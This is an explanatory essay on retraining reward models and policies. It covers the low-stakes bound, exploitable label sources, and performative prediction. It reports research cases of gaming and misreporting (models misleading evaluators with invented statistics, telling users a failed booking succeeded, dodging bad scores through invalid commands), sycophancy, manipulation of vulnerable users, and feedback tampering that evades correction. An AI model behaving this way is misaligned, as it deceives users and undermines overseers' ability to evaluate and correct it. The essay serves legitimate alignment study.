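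In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behavior over a long time counts. Developers can then train the system on the decisions it actually meets instead of anticipating difficult ones. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but further training corrects it, and by assumption the mistakes it makes in the meantime do little harm.

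He makes this precise with three quantities. T is the number of decisions the system makes. ρ is the most that any single decision can cost, assuming the system behaves well afterward. k is the delay, counted in decisions, before training on a decision can affect later ones. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that behaves well throughout, to be at most proportional to

ρk√T

The average loss per decision is then at most about ρk/√T, ignoring constant factors. If the delay k is 1,000 decisions, the bound after a million decisions is ρ, which guarantees nothing because no decision can lose more than ρ anyway. After 100 million decisions, the bound falls to a tenth of ρ. If the developers cut the delay to 10 decisions, it falls to a hundredth of ρ after only a million. Fast retraining and a small ρ therefore both matter a great deal.

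The argument first splits the total loss into the losses from individual decisions. Each loss is the difference between what the system did and what a well-behaved system would have done at that moment, assuming good behavior from then on. Training on fresh decisions tries to reduce exactly the sum of these differences. For simple learning problems with a convex loss function, which has no misleading local minima, mathematicians have proved that the total grows only with √T.

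Neural networks don't meet that condition. Christiano argues that it is still reasonable to expect a similar bound if training can find a well-behaved system without much more difficulty than a badly behaved one. He said the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this, and that he would change his view if other experiments were not.

A total loss that grows with √T means that mistakes become rarer over time, so the bound already assumes much of what the fourth premise needs. If each repair just led the policy to a new exploit that did similar damage, the total loss would grow in proportion to T and the average would never fall. The counseling experiment looks more like this second case, but it doesn't test Christiano's claim, because 200 steps is short and the policy's training signal was itself faulty.

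The argument does not apply when one decision can do lasting damage. Christiano's condition rules out systems that could quickly corrupt their own training process or take control of resources from people, since no later retraining would undo that. On a smaller scale, a counselor that mishandles a patient in crisis may cause harm that no update repairs, whereas the next update can fix a habit of saying "Okay" too often. The argument also fails for a released model that nobody updates, such as a published KataGo network, because the delay k is then unlimited.

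Developers can often limit the harm from exploits by training a policy in a simulation and testing it before release. Exploits that appear during training then do little harm beyond wasting computing. The Atari and Go experiments were of this kind. The risk is greater when the policy acts in the world during training, or when an exploit survives the tests and reaches users.

Low-stakes mistakes are also not enough if nobody can recognize them. Christiano's derivation assumes that developers can measure how good each decision was, and he expects finding an objective that does this to be the hard part. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, and argues that AI systems could still do great harm there if people couldn't understand what each step was doing. At least for tasks without a checkable answer, the counseling results cast doubt on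 a later reader's comment that existing techniques had largely solved the low-stakes problem. The counseling mistakes were low-stakes and the exploits were listed in plain English, but the labels for the repair came from language models and the reward model that the policy had just exploited.

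## Retraining without a reliable outcome

The counseling repair relied on weak labels, and developers of chatbots and coding assistants are often in a similar position, because no rules settle whether an essay is good or a conversation helped, as they settle who wins at Go. Retraining needs labels that mark exploits as bad, and these are harder to get for tasks whose outcomes are harder to check.

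Retraining corrects only part of an evaluator's error. For any behavior,

evaluator's score − true value = (evaluator's score − average label) + (average label − true value)

The average label is the mean of the labels the source would give if it judged the behavior many times. More labels shrink the first bracket but not the second, which is why a fooled labeler kept the policy on answer C in the toy example.

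Shared mistakes can therefore reverse a ranking that random mistakes would leave intact. Suppose labelers compare a sound answer with a flawed one. If random mistakes lead them to pick the flawed answer 10% of the time, the reward model still learns to rank the sound one higher. If the flawed answer is persuasive and they pick it 65% of the time, the reward model learns to score it log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 points higher than the sound one under the Bradley-Terry model. Collecting more labels reduces the standard error of that estimate from about 0.21 points after 100 comparisons to 0.02 after 10,000, but it doesn't correct the ranking.

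The second bracket can also grow even if the labelers don't change. Once the evaluator imitates them closely, the policy may be able to raise its score most easily by finding answers that the labelers overrate.

### Label sources from game rules to self-judgment

Label sources differ in how easily a policy can earn a good label without behaving well. The table lists them from hardest to easiest to exploit.

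| Label source | What decides the label | How bad behavior gets a good label |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game | The final position | The opponent shares the mistake and fails to punish it |
| Program tests and answer checks | Conditions that somebody wrote in advance | The output meets the conditions without doing the task |
| People | An opinion, usually formed in limited time | The answer looks right |
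| Another model as judge | A learned imitation of such opinions | The answer appeals to a bias of the judge |
| The policy itself | Its own opinion | The belief that produced the answer also approves it |

The order is rough, since a mathematician who reads a proof carefully is a better judge than a test that checks whether a file exists. Developers also combine sources. For instance, they may train a model judge on experts' scores, and the judge then depends on the quality of those scores.

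### Tests and answer checks

A program test runs code or inspects a file, so its result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But a person has to write the test's conditions, and the policy can meet them without doing the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls such shortcuts inevitable when developers train office assistants. An assistant may create an empty Excel file because the test checks only that a spreadsheet exists, or reply "Done" without doing anything. The guide recommends checking format, content and meaning together, which closes these gaps but can leave others.

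A strict test can also pass work that defeats the purpose of the exercise. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its Composer 2.5 model partly on projects from which the developers had deleted a feature. The model had to reimplement the feature, and its success was measured by the project's existing tests. According to a secondhand account on the website Random Chaos, the model sometimes recovered traces of the deleted code from cached files and compiled Java programs. Code recovered this way can work and pass every test, but the tests don't show whether the model wrote it.

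Checks of final answers in mathematics also accept lucky guesses. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers alone still often wrote invalid proofs and often judged flawed proofs to be valid.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a different side effect. The researchers trained a model on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than solutions from the starting model.

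Retraining is of limited use when the judge is a test, since a test doesn't learn. Somebody has to notice the trick and write a better check. This is often possible, because anyone who opens the spreadsheet can see that it is empty. A person judging a persuasive wrong answer may have no such evidence that it is wrong.

### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judge a model's answers before and after the model is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs, and paid them more for correct judgments.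 Evaluators had three minutes per question or ten per program, and could run the programs on their own test cases.

The team used three rewards. For the questions, one reward model imitated careful human judgments of similar arguments, and another learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This stood in for the judgment of human evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and 0.49 for the benchmark's full set of tests.

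The last column of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
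| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. With the first reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. Carelessness doesn't explain this, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate also rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every setup.

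The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented statistics that sounded authoritative and kept their arguments consistent, whereas the starting model had sometimes argued for one answer and then for the other. Their wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators resorted to running tests, and the programs often passed all of them.

This result came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, the model's correctness improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

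The experiment used fixed rewards, so it didn't test retraining. But the next round of training would use the evaluators' verdicts on the trained model's answers as labels. On the questions, the evaluators approved about two in three of the wrong answers, so a reward model retrained on those verdicts would learn to score such answers highly. More careful labels might work better, although the first reward model was trained on judgments from people who worked without time limits, and the policy trained with it still misled the evaluators. That reward model only imitated the careful judgments, so the result doesn't show that the careful judges would have been fooled.

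Developers who spot-check their model could be misled in the same way. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the deception by probing the model's internal activity. The probe worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on these models.

Experts face a milder version of the problem. Shao and colleagues found that labeling proofs by hand took longer as the problems got harder and the errors subtler.

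### Learning from users' reactions

Companies can collect enormous numbers of user reactions for free. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer at that moment, which is a weaker judgment than a trained labeler's comparison of two answers.

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In its early assessment, the company believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

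Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which looked good, and a trial with a small group of users, who seemed to like the new model. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, so it had much the same blind spot as the new reward. The only warning from a different source came from some expert testers, who said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users' signals were positive.

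OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. It restored the earlier model instead of trying to train the sycophancy away with more reactions of the same kind. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when the numbers look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its statement from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction may be a better label, but it still depends on users' opinions.

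The GPT-4o case shows the effect of adding one signal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effect of repeating the training loop. In each round, the current version of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot talked with simulated users, another language model supplied the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the chatbot trained on that round's ratings. The setup had no separate reward model that could go out of date.

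Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on, although the chatbot had started with safety training. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval. In another setting, it tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had worked. Their reactions accurately reflected how they felt given what they knew, as happened with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp.

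The researchers concede that their simulated users don't represent real ones in every setting, so they reran the therapy setting with most users giving sensible feedback and a small share open to manipulation. Even when that share was 2%, the chatbot learned to recognize those users from their background information and misbehaved mainly with them. Such behavior is easy to miss. At that share, a developer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The manipulative chatbots also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

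#### Companies that train on live responses

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours, after training on billions of tokens of user interactions. In live comparisons, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

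The policy also found two exploits in the reward. The training system discarded examples with invalid tool commands, such as a malformed request to read a file, so the policy learned to write invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail and avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions before risky edits, because the system didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Without intervention, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply.

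More frequent retraining would not have fixed either problem. The discarded examples never received a label, so each new version could only make the trick more common. Cursor's developers instead started counting broken commands as failures and changed the reward for edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploits easier to catch, because real users complain, while a simulated score goes up. That seems right for code, where users soon notice a tool that doesn't work, but less so for flattery, which users tend to like.

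Meta was more cautious with its AI characters, which chat with people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model, each with fresh conversations and labels. Meta based the main reward on trained annotators' comparisons, because data on users' behavior stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Meta tested five kinds of user reaction and kept two, whether the user continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs-up, but used these only to help select training examples. Nie and colleagues call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

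Meta also tried to keep superficial habits from influencing the labels. It filtered out pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis, and asked annotators whether each response followed a repetitive template. The template question addresses the kind of repetition that single comparisons missed in the counseling experiments.

Seven of the eight models released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth. This is good evidence that people's comparisons can support many rounds of improvement. But Meta's goal was engagement, and it measured success by users' behavior, so the trials can't show whether longer conversations were good for users.

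Users' written replies may carry more information than their clicks. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on natural feedback from a fixed set of real conversations and found clear gains for individual users. The researchers expect major gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own users, but they didn't test one.

### Model judges

A language model can label answers much faster than people can, so its labels can keep up with a policy in training. Wang and colleagues note that using these labels only changes whose errors the policy can exploit. The evaluator approximates another model's approximation of human values, and the policy can learn to produce answers that model rates highly. Wang and colleagues also describe attacks in which text hidden in an answer steers a model judge to the verdict the attacker wants. These attacks show that judges have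 weaknesses, but researchers designed them, so they don't show that a policy would find those weaknesses in ordinary training.

Williams and colleagues used model judges to remove problematic simulated conversations before the chatbot trained on them. This worked somewhat better than adding safety data to the training, which barely reduced the harmful behavior even though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. But in some settings, filtering led the chatbot to manipulate users more subtly, and the judge did not catch it. More generally, training a policy against a detector can teach it to avoid detection as well as to avoid the behavior.

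### Evaluators that train alongside the policy

Some methods train the evaluator and the policy together, so that neither gets far ahead of the other. Whether this works seems to depend mostly on what keeps the evaluator's judgments accurate.

Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier game uses math problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, rates how convincing they are. The prover earns reward for convincing solutions that are correct when it plays a helpful role, and for convincing solutions that are wrong when it plays a sneaky one. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture of solutions from the earlier rounds, labeled using the known answers.

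The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues measured this by training separate sneaky provers against it and counting the training steps they needed to find an exploit. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round of training. When it was a thousandth of the prover's size, this was true only from the fourth round on.

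They also ran an experiment that closely resembles iterated RLHF. The prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for the verifier's score. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, and the next verifier then trained on correctly labeled samples from the whole round. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, and with some mid-sized verifiers it eventually stopped collapsing within the 8,000 steps. This is some of the best evidence that retraining works for language models, but every label was correct, and the problems were easy, each with a single answer to check against.

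Proofs have no answer key, so Shao and colleagues trained their verifier on expert scores. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and a language model learned to analyze proofs and predict the scores. If the model predicted s′ and the expert's score was s, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

This left an exploit in the evaluator's own training. If a proof deserved 0.5, the verifier could earn full reward by predicting 0.5 and inventing a flaw to justify it. The researchers therefore had experts grade the analyses too and trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the flaws in an analysis are real. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The meta-verifier's average grade for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the predicted scores, but part of the rise could come from the verifier learning to satisfy the meta-verifier.

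As the proofs improved, the team needed labels for new ones. It ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check every flaw the verifier reported. Proofs with enough confirmed flaws received the lowest score, and those in which no run found a genuine flaw received a 1. The team sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labeling entirely. Shao and colleagues report good agreement with experts in quality checks. Human graders gave the final model's proofs 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition.

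*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) went further and used one model as both policy and evaluator. In each training step, the model solves math and coding problems with checkable answers, ranks answers that people or other models have already ranked, and writes eight answers to each open-ended request. It scores those eight answers itself, and the scores serve as its reward for these requests. The model scored 44.84 on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark, compared with 42.24 for the same starting model trained with a separate reward model.

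The most informative result came from leaving out the stored rankings. Lu and colleagues measured the model's judgment with RewardBench, which tests how often a judge prefers the better of two answers.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.22 |
| Checkable problems and open-ended requests | 62.39 |
| Stored rankings and open-ended requests | 84.70 |
| Stored rankings and checkable problems | 85.15 |
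| Stored rankings only, as a separate reward model | 83.55 |

Without outside preferences, the model hardly improved as a judge. It was also learning from mathematics problems with reliable answers, but this didn't make it a good judge of other tasks. Lu and colleagues conclude that self-generated rewards are not enough to build a reliable evaluator, at least when training starts from a base model without instruction training. Wang and colleagues cite this as evidence that human preference data is strictly necessary, but one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model can't establish that.

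The stored rankings are also old. They keep the evaluator's general judgment sound, but nobody outside the model judges its latest answers. If the model learned an exploit that the rankings don't cover, nothing in the method would label it as an exploit.

### Settling on a shared mistake

Some methods drop outside data from the training loop. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model writes answers, grades them and trains on its own preferences. Both its answers and its grading improved over the rounds, although the researchers expect the gains to level off.

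*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The reward uses no outside information, so the model learns to favor what it already finds plausible. This can help or hurt, depending on which answer starts out more likely. Suppose each round maximizes the reward minus the KL divergence from the previous round's model. The new probability of an answer is then proportional to the square of the old one. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the wrong answer's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96% over three rounds.

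If the model starts out right 60% of the time, the same rounds make it right 96% of the time. Self-rewarding therefore strengthens whichever answer the model already favors. This can improve reasoning, where a capable model's most common answer is often correct, and the 2026 paper cites work in which such rewards beat trained reward models. But it adds no information that could correct the model when its most common answer is wrong.

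A label source outside the loop can cause the same kind of lock-in if it shares the mistake. Training stops changing the evaluator and the policy once the evaluator reproduces the source's labels and the policy gives the answer that the evaluator scores highest. If the source overrates answer C, both conditions hold when the policy gives C every time. New labels from the source don't reveal the mistake because they repeat it. This is why the guarantee for repaired rewards, under which a policy that stops changing is a good sign, depends on correct preferences.

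A policy and its evaluator are more likely to share mistakes when they are alike. In the prover-verifier game, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result. KataGo had a similar problem when both players in a game used the same network and misjudged the same rings of stones.

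Shao and colleagues' automatic labels carry this risk because each round's proof writer starts from the current verifier, and later verifiers start from a model trained to both write and verify proofs. Running the verifier many times catches flaws that it detects only occasionally. If each run has an independent 10% chance of detecting a flaw, all 64 runs miss it in only about one in 850 proofs. But if the verifier never flags a certain kind of flawed step, all 64 runs miss it, and the faulty proof enters the training data with a perfect score. The meta-verifier can't help, because it only checks flaws that some run has reported.

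### Giving people better help

If AI assistance helps labelers spot persuasive mistakes, their labels become more accurate, and retraining can pass that improvement on to the evaluator. One form of assistance is a critic, a model that points out possible flaws in an answer. Another is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge.

The argument for critics is that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. In 2025, Shao and colleagues used this to speed up labeling by showing their experts several of the verifier's analyses of each proof, but they didn't measure whether the experts became more accurate. Their verifier also tended to invent flaws, which suggests that a critic trained only to reach the right score could send people looking for problems that don't exist.

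In a 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues report the same weakness in model judges that explain their scores. A judge can reach the right score for unsound reasons, so newer methods also train on the quality of the explanation. The survey also describes evidence that a strong model may satisfy a weak supervisor on the qualities the supervisor can assess while neglecting others. Critics would help most by making the neglected qualities visible to the supervisor.

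Debate has had mixed results. Kirchner and colleagues review studies in which people judged answers about long texts. In a 2022 study, debate didn't help judges who were short of time. Later studies found that debate helped people more than advice from a single, possibly misleading model. They also found that debaters trained only to persuade, with no access to correct answers, still helped non-experts. Debaters in these tasks could mostly support their claims with verified quotations, which aren't available for arguments about a complex program or a piece of advice.

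Developers can also train the policy to write answers that are easier to check. In the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly over the rounds of training, even though the training targeted a small verifier rather than people. The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers. In an experiment where the prover trained on the verifier's score alone, the verifier became harder to fool, but a pilot study with some design flaws found no significant change in people's accuracy. Making an evaluator harder to fool therefore doesn't necessarily make answers easier for people to judge.

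Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on AI assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. An AI critic that catches ordinary errors may do little against answers that training has selected for getting past human judges, and the next policy learns to get past the critic too.

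## When the policy shapes the data that retrain its evaluator

A frozen evaluator has errors, but the policy cannot add to them. Retraining lets the policy add errors, because the next evaluator learns from labels on the policy's own behavior. This gives the policy some influence over how developers will score it later. That influence can do damage even if the policy plans nothing, and a policy that did plan could use it deliberately.

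### A prediction that changes its own target

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions change the data used to retrain them. Their example is a bank that judges a loan applicant to be risky and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes default more likely, so the applicant's record seems to confirm the bank's judgment. When the bank retrains on such records, its data reflect its own earlier decisions as well as its applicants.

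A reward model influences its data through the policy, because the answers that people label have already shifted toward whatever it scores highly.

In the simplest case, the model is a single number, an estimate of some average. If the current estimate is θ, the outcomes it brings about average 1 + εθ, where ε measures how strongly the estimate affects the outcomes. Retraining to minimize squared error sets the estimate to the new average, so

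next estimate = 1 + ε × current estimate

For a reward model, the number could be the score for a habit such as opening replies with a joke. The score determines how often the policy jokes, which in turn affects how much people like the jokes. ε is positive if people grow fonder of the jokes with familiarity and negative if they tire of them, and in both cases they label honestly.

The table starts from an estimate of 0. The last column fits each estimate to the two latest batches of data instead of one.

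| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = −1.2 | ε = −1.2, two latest batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.24 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.88 | −0.49 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 1.59 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 1.97 | −0.90 | 0.30 |
| Stable value | 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With ε = 0.5, the gap to the stable value halves every round. With ε = −1.2, a stable value also exists, but each round lands on the other side of it and 20% farther away. A high score makes the jokes common, people tire of them, and the next score falls too far. Perdomo and colleagues work through this case only for positive ε. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the full condition, which is that retraining converges only if ε lies between −1 and 1, unless it starts at the stable value.

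Including older data in retraining can steady the process. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. In the last column, pooling two batches averages errors in opposite directions, so the estimate settles. This is another reason to keep old comparisons, an approach that also worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulation.

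For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β

ε is the most that the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. The loss has a curvature of at least γ in the parameters, and β limits how fast its slope changes with the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1 for this bound to guarantee convergence.

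The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. In one counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 when the estimate is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the estimates alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

A policy that always gives the top-scoring answer reacts just as abruptly, but a KL penalty makes the reaction gradual. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and the reward model scores one 0.1 higher. A policy that maximizes the reward minus the KL divergence gives that answer 52% of the time. With a penalty a hundredth as strong, it gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time, and it would switch almost completely to the other answer if the next reward model reversed the gap. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did no more than early stopping when the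 reward model was frozen. Under retraining, it might also keep the loop from oscillating.

### What a stable point leaves open

At a stable point, retraining returns the same evaluator. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces do not refute it, even though a better model may exist.

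Suppose the policy always gives answer A, which is worth 7 and scores 7. Another answer, E, is worth 9, but the evaluator scores it 4. People label only A, and their labels agree with the evaluator's score, so retraining changes nothing and E could stay underrated forever. This stability shows only that the evaluator fits the labels on the policy's current behavior.

When the model's influence on the data is weak, Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies close to the one with the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces. This guarantee weakens as the influence grows. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to a model that maximizes this loss. The case satisfies ε < γ/β, so even reliable convergence does not ensure a low loss.

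Developers might not want the lowest-loss model either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (predicting the current data well) from steering (changing the data so that they become easier to predict). In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads more often when the model predicts heads more strongly. With illustrative numbers, a prediction of 75% is exactly right once announced. But predicting 83% gives the lowest average error, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. An evaluator optimized in this way could lower its loss by making the policy's answers easier to score, whether or not the answers improved.

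### Labels that the policy cannot move

Strong influence is not necessarily fatal. Hardt assumes that the labels contain some component that the model cannot affect, a stable signal, and adds a penalty δ on the size of the predictions. The rule becomes

next estimate = (1 + ε × current estimate) / (1 + δ)

This converges whenever the size of ε is below 1 + δ. With ε = −1.2 and δ = 0.5, the estimate settles at 0.37 instead of 0.45. The penalty shrinks the estimates but can preserve their order. In Hardt's example, clicks on a platform depend 90% on the model's own ranking and 10% on item quality, but repeated training with a suitable penalty still ends up ranking items by quality.

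That result requires the model's influence to be equally strong for every item, which is doubtful when some answers are more persuasive than others. Suppose one answer has a stable signal of 1 and each point of score adds 0.1 to its next label, while another has a signal of 0.8 and each point adds 0.5. Without a penalty, each score settles at the signal divided by one minus the influence, so the better answer scores 1.11 and the worse one 1.60. A penalty of δ = 2 narrowly restores the right order, with scores of 0.34 and 0.32. In practice, nobody knows the influence on each kind of answer, so developers could not tell how strong the penalty should be.

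The evaluator must also keep receiving the stable signal. Hardt analyzes language models trained repeatedly on a mixture of real text and the previous model's text, and finds that each round multiplies the remaining error by the share of model-made data. The same arithmetic applies to an evaluator that learns from its own judgments and accurate outside labels. If 90% of the labels are its own, each round removes 10% of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the original error takes 22 rounds. If developers keep every batch in a growing pool, the error falls only in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1, and the same reduction takes on the order of ten billion rounds. Keeping old data is therefore sound advice for people's labels but risky for labels the evaluator produced itself.

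### An agent that chooses whom to ask

In all of these cases the policy only follows the scores. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that learns its reward function while maximizing it and can predict how its actions will affect what it learns.

Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as the goal. Success as a banker brings a reward of 10, and success as a doctor brings 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who maximizes the eventual reward asks the mother, and so chooses the answer while appearing to ask for guidance.

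Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable because the reward function the agent can expect to end up with depends on its behavior. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world fix the reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either one just tells the child which answer is right.

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenced. Suppose a coin toss will decide which color an agent plays in a chess game. Before the toss, the agent can choose to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead of if it wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

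The researchers also trained agents on the parents example in a small grid world, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother and back before collecting the banker's money, earning 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 under the same reward function, but if the agent didn't ask, its reward function stayed an equal mixture of the banker and doctor ones. The detour was worse under either reward function, and was worthwhile only because it changed which one applied.

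When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them. It went for the money and earned 4.9 under the mixture, but −0.1 under the doctor reward that either parent would have given it. Cursor's coding model similarly learned to write invalid commands to avoid a bad score, though without that foresight.

The proposed fix is to define the reward by what would have happened without the agent. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent told to maximize whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can rig this by writing the note itself. If it is told instead to maximize the reward that somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, writing the note achieves nothing. In the grid world, the equivalent rule used the answer that the mother would give by default, and the agent trained under it went directly to the right goal.

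This fix conflicts with the purpose of retraining, which is to let people react to what the policy does. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process requires designers to settle much more in advance. A frozen evaluator trivially meets this condition, since the policy's actions cannot affect it, but people cannot correct it either. Labeling only the answers of a fixed reference policy would also meet the condition, but it would miss the exploits that only the trained policy produces.

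### Feedback tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term feedback tampering for an agent's influence on how developers train or update its reward function. They distinguish it from ordinary gaming, in which the agent exploits a reward function without changing it. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent has to learn from its user whether rocks or diamonds are worth collecting. It discovers that tampering with its reward function and dodging the user's corrections pays better. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, gives influencing the users who train a learned reward model as the typical form of feedback tampering.

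The analysis uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so raises its reward. Influencing a variable can therefore be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decisions to its reward. Retraining creates a path from the policy's answers to the labels, then to the new reward model, then to later rewards, which doesn't exist when the reward model is frozen. Remedies of this kind work by removing arrows from such paths.

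Everitt and colleagues stress that a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot show that one is present, because an arrow marks only a possible influence. They also leave open whether a system would need advanced causal reasoning to use a path of such arrows. Their model describes an agent that learns and acts in the same environment. They expect many of the results to carry over in some form when data collection and training are separate, as in iterated RLHF, but they did not work out that case.

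### Whether ordinary training rewards steering

Both analyses assume that the agent's objective includes rewards received after its reward function changes. Ordinary language model training uses only the current evaluator's score for each answer. Suppose an honest answer scores 6.8, while another scores 6.0 but would lead labelers to raise every score by 2 in the next round. Training makes the second answer less likely because it doesn't count the later gain.

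Steering can still spread if it raises the reward immediately. An answer that flatters the labeler may score higher now and also shift what the labeler approves of later. The algorithm reinforces the answer for its higher score, and the later shift follows as a side effect. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings learned to manipulate users in this way within single conversations, without needing to plan for the next round.

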